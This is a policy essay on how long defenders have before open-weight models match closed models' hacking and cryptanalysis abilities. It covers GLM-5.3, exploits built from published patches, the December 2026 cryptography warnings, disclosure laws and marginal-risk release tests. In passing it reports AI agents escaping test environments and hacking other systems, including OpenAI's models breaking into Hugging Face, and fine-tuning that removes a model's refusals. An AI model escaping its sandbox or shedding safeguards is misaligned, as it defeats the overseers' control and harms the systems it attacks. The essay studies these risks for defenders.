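Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, ten weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. The following week, Uren reports, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats".

An organisation that began work when it read the agencies' warning had about nine weeks until the end of Z.ai's hold, compared with 20 weeks for one that had acted on Anthropic's public announcement in April. The warning may have persuaded people who had dismissed the announcement as marketing, but it came late for many kinds of repair.

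The American cybersecurity agency CISA also changed how organisations should decide which flaws to fix first. Its directive BOD 26-04 replaces the old severity scores with a method based on four variables, according to IBM's podcast episode *GLM-5.2*. The order of repairs matters more when AI tools find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

Some people in the industry thought the fuss about Mythos Preview was overdone. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own AI system did better than Mythos on several tests. If so, defenders outside Glasswing were better equipped than they seemed. But attackers could have used other tools too, in which case the lag gave less protection than its length suggests.

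In late July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to this level of hacking ability because open-weight models did not yet have it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within a few weeks.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it needed the two-week hold to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Baptista and Chen report that he took this as a sign that such companies were managing risk in more sophisticated ways.

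Z.ai's partners had started work before the announcement. They included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), they used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios describes them as high or critical.

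To help defenders more broadly, Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to check code for flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Wagner called the plan a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an advantage. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai released the model to everyone soon afterwards, under a licence that lets people modify it freely.

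Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview. A maintainer who got a report on August 14 could perhaps have written a patch by August 28, but few users would have installed it by then. The two-week delay was more useful as a deadline, because defenders knew roughly when a model of this kind would become available to everyone and could hurry through updates they had been putting off.

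Z.ai also said it would keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, a restriction that could hold only on its own service.

American reactions were less favourable. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate such models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argued that the release made both sides of the argument more credible, because the model was plainly capable and Z.ai had taken some care with it.

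A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, followed in September. At the time, jyn wrote that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that the remaining hard part was getting fixes to the people who needed them. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start on malicious actors.

### Exploits built from published fixes

Publishing a fix can put people at risk until they install it. Anyone can read changes to open-source code, and a change that repairs a flaw is a strong clue to what the flaw was. Working backwards from the change to an attack used to take a skilled person a lot of time, which gave everyone else a chance to update.

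Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that AI had largely removed this protection. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 recent Firefox patches it was given. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's public models could do some of this with their safeguards off, though less often.

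Epoch AI's October experiments showed that GLM-5.3 could do it too, for about $1,000 an exploit, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

Mozilla was one of the best-prepared defenders. It had early access to Mythos Preview, repaired flaws at 14 times its normal rate, and ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix. Even so, there was still a gap between when it published a change to its code and when users received it. Finding more flaws can make this problem worse for a while, because each published fix gives attackers another clue. To close the gap, a software maker has to ship fixes sooner or keep them private until they ship.

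Browsers at least update quickly. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment and connected devices such as cameras, door controls and heating systems. Owners of this equipment often don't know exactly what they have and rarely install patches, so a few extra months of lag may make little difference unless they change how they maintain it.

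### Lambert's argument

On October 6, Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the fears about GLM-5.3 had not come true. In Blanco's summary, Lambert's case was that the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

Lambert also argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but thought they would have looked like existing trends speeding up. In his view, people who warned of crippling attacks had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail.

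In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin warned that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", a vaguer claim that is harder to prove wrong.

What some people called Black October came two weeks after Lambert's essay. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight security problems from about a week. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, which let attackers run commands on web servers that use the programming language PHP. Another was a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code.

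Many of these were discoveries rather than attacks. The GitLab flaw had been in the software since 2014, and the company fixed it. An Indian company that issues security certificates was using very weak keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said that Claude, a closed model, had broken them in a single request. Cases like these are consistent with AI helping people, many of them defenders, find old mistakes.

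But there were real break-ins too. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for breaking into the software company ConnectWise. The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool that runs AI agents to probe for weaknesses. It targeted Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, with about 2,900 login attempts a minute, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. As with the attack on Taiwan's government, the use of an open-source tool doesn't show that an open-weight model was involved.

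Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his earlier essay but admits to being nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working.

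He rightly points out that a working exploit, like the one in Epoch AI's Firefox attack, is only one part of a crime. The attacker also has to set up a malicious website, attract visitors and use the files it collects. A model that makes one of these steps much cheaper doesn't necessarily increase the number of successful crimes in proportion.

### What the absence of reports can show

By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 14 weeks. Lambert's second essay covers only the first nine. In a slightly more recent count, from November 9, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. They were already using one of them in May, before either GLM model came out.

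VulnCheck takes this low number as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic found and that have since become public. An attacker who finds a new flaw with GLM-5.3 has good reason not to report it, so the flaw would not appear in the count.

The lack of attributed attacks is also hard to interpret. Investigators can sometimes work out who attacked a company, but they can seldom tell which model the attacker ran on a private server. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly linking each one to the model, the chance that they would have linked none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Nobody knows the real chance of linking an attack to the model, but if it is anywhere near 5%, one would expect a lack of attributions even if criminals were using the model.

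Investigations take time as well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many weeks passed before everyone understood what had happened, according to an interview published by ChinaTalk. The models were running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company was willing to explain what happened. Investigators would have less information about an attack by a criminal group.

Saxe expects criminals to adapt open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. This harm would not look like a hacking catastrophe, and counts of exploited software flaws would not include it.

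People would notice a disaster even if nobody could identify the model behind it. Hospitals, banks and power companies did not start failing in large numbers in September, or at least through October, which is evidence against the most alarming forecasts for the first weeks after a release. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in attacks, which Lambert also expects.

His claim about April is harder to support. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent 143 days on repairs. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers could have used them to look for the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla was still fixing, and thousands more in other companies' products. September was quiet after months of repairs, which doesn't show that April would have been quiet after a leak.

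Still, the slow progress on open-source software supports Lambert's argument. When Z.ai's hold ended, most of Anthropic's open-source findings had not reached a maintainer, and a model able to find and exploit many such flaws was about to be free to download. If unrepaired flaws and a capable model were enough to cause a disaster within weeks, one should probably have happened. Attackers may lack the people or the motive to exploit every flaw they can, or they may need longer than two months.

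## Whether the warning reaches those who could act on it

Defenders get no warning from a closed model unless its developer looks for the dangerous capability and reports it in enough detail for others to act. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, though only selected organisations could use the model. Other warnings have been later or vaguer. One was an open letter published on August 27, 2026, the day before Z.ai's hold on the weights of GLM-5.3 ended. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

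On September 1, before broadly releasing its Astra model, OpenAI gave a more specific warning that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders can use a threshold to judge how worried to be, but not to decide which systems to repair.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

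On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers). Eight technology companies backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

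Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI added that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

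Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC called for "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable.

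Some companies also knew more than the public. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote that the company had received a briefing but could not share all the details. Academic cryptographers said little. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST posted one short statement, which named no algorithms, and did not link to it from its home page.

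It is unclear how long after the first discovery the public heard the warning. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If so, the public heard one to two months after the first discovery, which would take up between a third and two-thirds of a three-month lag.

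### Comparing the migration with the lag

If open-weight models could find the same weaknesses three to seven months after the December 2 announcement, attackers could start using them at some point between early March and early July 2027. The table compares these dates with the schedules in Martin's article, Matishak and Martin's article, and Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), using the latest date each schedule allows.

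| Systems | Deadline | Months after December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | first half of 2027 | up to 7 |
| Google's own | 2029 | up to 37 |
| Highest-priority British systems | end of 2030 | 49 |
| High-value US federal systems, encryption keys | 2030 | up to 49 |
| High-value US federal systems, digital signatures | 2031 | up to 61 |
| All US federal systems | 2035 | up to 109 |

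Anthropic and OpenAI could be a few months late if the lag is short, though they plan to move critical systems first. The other schedules run years past even a seven-month lag. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, which would still be far too late. NIST has promised a faster timetable.

Much of the work needed to meet these deadlines is already done. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, also need replacing. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor expects the most difficulty in critical infrastructure and in organisations short of money and staff.

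### Why the usual lag may not apply to a discovery

Published estimates of the lag measure how long open-weight models take to match the skills of closed models. But if a closed model finds a mathematical weakness, anyone who learns what it is can use it without the model. A leaked document could therefore end the warning time immediately, even if open-weight models were still years behind.

The lag could also be much longer than seven months. A breakthrough may take many attempts and experts who can recognise a promising idea. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of finding the weakness, while a model with a one-in-100,000 chance needs about 70,000. Both would score close to zero on an ordinary benchmark, which would not reveal the hundredfold difference in the number of attempts they need.

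Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security". The governments most likely to exploit it may not need open-weight models, because they have their own mathematicians and may have their own AI systems. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

Encryption also differs from software repair because attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. If an organisation switches in June 2027 and an attack becomes practical in 2028, its new messages are safe but anyone who recorded the old ones can read them. For information that must stay secret for years, each month before the switch adds to what attackers will eventually be able to read, even if the organisation finishes well before the attack becomes practical.

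### How much detail to publish

A detailed warning helps defenders decide what to replace first. If only certain elliptic curves (one common basis for encryption) were weak, an organisation with old equipment could use another method for a while. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA, an older method, as one stopgap. But if the warning names the weak algorithm, rivals also learn where to look, and even if it doesn't, they learn that a search is worth funding.

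In this case, defenders could act on a vague warning because a replacement already existed. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in July that the internet was already moving to post-quantum algorithms, so there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). A hospital can install the new software without knowing how an attack works. A vague warning would help much less against a danger with no ready remedy.

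The secrecy about which algorithms were weak began to fail within hours of the NSA's announcement. That day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the guidance with the agency's usual recommendations and concluded, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack worked on ordinary computers, because AI companies had found it and nobody had announced a leap in quantum computing.

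His inference could be wrong, since the guidance does not call the methods it tells operators to remove broken, and none of them is currently approved for these networks. But Bruce Schneier then heard from a source he considers reliable that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. The New York Times report also points to elliptic curves.

Rivals with the necessary expertise therefore had a good lead to follow by the evening of December 2, while ordinary defenders had conflicting advice. Prince told people to assume that RSA was at risk too. Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Some people online feared that banks were days or weeks from exposure (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography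 research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). If Valsorda was right, officials could have named the affected family of algorithms without revealing much more to rivals.

An unrelated publication added to the confusion. On November 30, Anthropic released theoretical results that slightly weakened confidence in two of the new post-quantum standards. Two days later, the government told everyone to adopt those same standards quickly. Anyone who thought the two announcements were about the same discovery could reasonably have decided to wait.

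Without details, people also have to trust whoever gives the warning. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which, as Soghoian recalls, has secretly put backdoors into standards. The NCSC's confirmation helps, but outside experts can check a discovery properly only if they can see it. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green says some attacks are easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Modest improvements on known attacks are harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

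Green was discussing two attacks from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them was fairly safe. Anthropic told the government and a group of outside cryptographers about the November results before publishing. It has been most secretive about the discovery that affects working systems. That is sensible, but it means the public gets the least evidence about the most dangerous discoveries.

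A vague warning can also make defenders overreact. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will take down important systems, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority instead of an emergency.

Some people would prefer to restrict American AI companies' research into cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI object that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they are right that a ban would leave the weaknesses in place. A ban would also remove a source of warning. The companies' own new safeguards could have a similar but smaller effect, because they make models less likely to help develop attacks on common cryptography, which may hinder academics who would have published their findings.

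### What the law requires developers to report

Three laws require frontier developers to disclose information about risk, but none clearly required the December announcement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, but not the discovery of a dangerous skill during a test.

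SB 53 does cover some unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. By some measures the lag is three months, so an open-weight model could match a closed one before the next summary is due.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It probably wouldn't cover a spy agency using a mathematical weakness to read other people's messages.

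New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This deadline is much shorter than California's, but both apply only after an incident.

Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a set amount of training computation. The notice can come before release, but it includes little information about what the model can do. These developers must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

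The Commission may soon have to decide what that exemption covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers such testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

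Even a broader duty to report would mainly inform officials. Software maintainers and hospitals would still depend on those officials to pass the warning on.

### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest internal models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

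If the companies did this, most outside testers would lose access to the best models, and defenders could not use them to find flaws. Published estimates of the lag leave out unreleased models, so they could shrink even if the companies' internal lead was growing. The public might first learn of a dangerous capability from an open-weight release, when anyone could already use it.

Warning time depends more on what a company discloses than on whether it releases the model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in October. If the company releases its model in March, and people notice the danger at once, they have seven months to prepare. If it keeps the model internal but announces the danger in February, they have eight months, though they can't use the model to help them prepare. If it keeps the model internal and doesn't disclose the danger, they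 have no time to prepare.

Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings show that a developer can warn people about a model it has not released to the public. But a company has less commercial reason to publicise the capabilities of a model it uses only for its own research than those of a model it sells. California requires a public summary of a model's risks only when the model is released, so a developer would never have to publish one for a model it only used internally.

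## Marginal-risk reasoning and the rising baseline

The lag also depends on how developers decide that a model is safe to publish. Several of the largest developers assess a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it would add beyond what people can already do. This test is sensible for any one release, but a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each one passes, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

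### What marginal risk means

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Some of the same researchers had recommended this comparison in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the idea in its 2024 report on open-weight models. According to CSIS, NIST's updated guidelines on misuse also include it.

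The method has six steps. An analyst names a threat and the people behind it, then works out what the risk and the defences would be without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

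They also worked through two examples. Open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. Attackers already had other tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this purpose.

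That low rating came with the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since the release of GLM-5.3, mainly defenders who can use the newest closed models have had that advantage, so the 2024 rating is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and wanted analysts to repeat the assessment as models improve.

The marginal-risk test works well for a single release. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, withholding it protects nobody. The test also requires analysts to check how well a closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe. And it is practical, because testers can give two models the same tasks and see which does better. Nobody can reliably estimate the total risk from a model, since catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances.

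Other industries use similar comparisons. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, mention a European transport rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. In transport, the baseline tends to get safer as operators retire old equipment. Nobody can retire a published model, so the baseline for open weights only gets more dangerous unless defences improve.

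### How small increases add up

Suppose developers may publish a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from everything already public. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 5%. All ten pass, but the total rises by 63%:

total risk after ten releases = starting risk × 1.05^10 ≈ starting risk × 1.63

A single release that added 63% would fail by a wide margin. Five equal steps to the same total would each add 10.3% and narrowly fail, while six would each add 8.5% and pass. A developer can therefore pass by releasing more often. *Marginal Risk is BS* makes this objection and adds that the number of developers matters too. If ten companies each add only 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

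The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure risk this precisely. Ten important open-weight releases would take about two years at the 2026 pace on Lambert's timeline.

Risks from several developers can overlap, so the total can be less than their sum. A commenter on *Marginal Risk is BS* imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The first such system decides the outcome. Two developers give an 86.4% chance of disaster and three give 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The essay's author agreed that such risks overlap, and replied that simple addition works better when the risks are small.

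The misuse risks from different models overlap similarly, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. Ten equally capable models are therefore not ten times as dangerous as one. The total risk rises only if successive models are more capable, cheaper to run or easier to adapt, but open-weight models have been improving in all these ways.

Imprecise tests make the rising baseline harder to notice. If testers can't reliably distinguish models that score less than five points apart, each new model can score four points higher than the last and still count as no advance. After ten such releases, the best score would be 40 points higher.

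Open-weight models have not always improved at hacking in small steps. Judged by its ExploitBench score, GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but added nothing to what Mythos Preview could already do.

The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result of a marginal-risk assessment. If analysts compare an open-weight model with the best closed model and ignore the closed model's safeguards and restricted access, every open-weight release behind the frontier looks harmless. The comparison gives the same result whether the lag is a month or a year, even though the lag may be all the time defenders have.

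According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers can compare a model with the technology of about 2023, before modern AI systems, or with the most dangerous models already available. The second comparison allows total risk to keep rising. The paper finds that developers do not consistently say which comparison they use.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

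OpenAI's preparation for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented use of marginal-risk reasoning for an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars of computing power, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch.

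They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which a model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string.

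Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in protocols. On a new troubleshooting test, it clearly beat all three rivals. In SecureBio's tests, it was roughly level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing.

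Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model completed any simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or managing time badly, which training on security puzzles did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be feasible when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably alert someone on a live network.

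OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models. The comparison was cautious, since the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through further training, so the small gain in hacking was specific to gpt-oss and OpenAI's training.

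The baseline rose while the study was under way. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it could not include them. Gpt-oss then joined the baseline, and later developers could point to it as already public.

Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" thresholds without a clear jump. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, and the model stayed below High even after fine-tuning.

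### Clauses about other developers' models

OpenAI's decision concerned one open-weight model, but marginal-risk reasoning also affects safeguards on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table lists the framework versions they examined.

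| Company | Version | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
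| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

These provisions spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The company broadened that exception in October 2024, and by April 2025 the other five companies had provisions of their own.

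OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a system, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

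OpenAI was still using that version in the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

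The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, separates security (such as protecting weights from theft) from safety. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6 as allowing companies to take open models into account when deciding how much security a model needs. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety. Markus Anderljung, one of Williams's co-authors, was a vice-chair in drafting the code.

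The rule on security makes sense for a model no better than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. Relaxing the safeguards on a hosted model is riskier. The hosted model may have far more users than the open-weight one, including people who would never set up their own copy, and some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users.

### Effects on warning time

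Marginal-risk reasoning can shorten the lag by removing a developer's reason to wait. Suppose an open-weight developer would wait three months to release a model with a sudden 30-point advance in hacking, so that defenders could prepare. If several developers instead make the same advance in six steps of five points, each may see no need to wait. A lag that would have been six months is then three. Defenders who need two months to learn of the danger and get access to a closed model then have one month of warning time instead of four.

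Small steps may also delay the warning. A report that a new model is slightly better than the last is unlikely to make a hospital change its plans. After six such reports, the hospital faces the same danger as it would after one alarming report, but perhaps nobody has told it.

For closed models, the main problem is that each capability level covers a range of abilities. An open-weight model might barely reach High while a closed model is far above that threshold but still below Critical. If the closed model's developer relaxed its safeguards because of the open-weight model, attackers could get abilities that no open-weight model had yet, and the lag would no longer protect against the misuse of those abilities.

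OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets the condition. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do so reliably. A company may not know what a competitor's model can do or how good its hidden safeguards are, and commercial pressure may bias its judgement. Open-weight models are easier to assess, because anyone can download one, test it and see how easily its refusals can be removed. A company that wanted to use such a clause could therefore justify it most easily by pointing to an open-weight release.

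In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI became more cautious. After Astra's test results and the Hugging Face break-in, it paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios. It also said it was tightening its monitoring and security. OpenAI had not rushed to lower its standards by then, though a company that tightens its safeguards after an alarming incident can still relax them later for commercial reasons.

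### Why withholding may achieve little

Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning reply that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, refusing to publish another one deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool without making anyone safer.

*Marginal Risk is BS* argues against this reasoning with the example of a biology laboratory whose security is so poor that it runs a 1% risk of causing a pandemic each month. Another laboratory being just as careless would not excuse it. However, a second careless laboratory would almost double the risk, because either could have an accident, while a second equivalent open-weight model would not, because the same attacker would use one or the other.

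The reply is therefore right about exact substitutes, but real models are seldom that similar. Williams and colleagues say misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because attackers can combine models with different strengths. Cost also matters, because gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics processor and so could help someone who lacks the hardware for a much larger rival such as Kimi K2.

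A developer may also be responsible for harm that it could not have prevented alone. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers when several models contribute to one injury.

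The other common reply is that openness helps defenders. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that improve automated tests for software flaws. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights also reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. They let people outside AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it for safety research, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay concedes that open weights may speed up AI progress in general, which it says is probably harmful.

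These benefits belong in any decision about a release, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot weigh them against the risks. For warning time, though, the timing of the benefits matters, and an open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which rapid AI progress gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. Giving defenders early access to closed models helps them use that window in a way that a simultaneous release to everyone does not.

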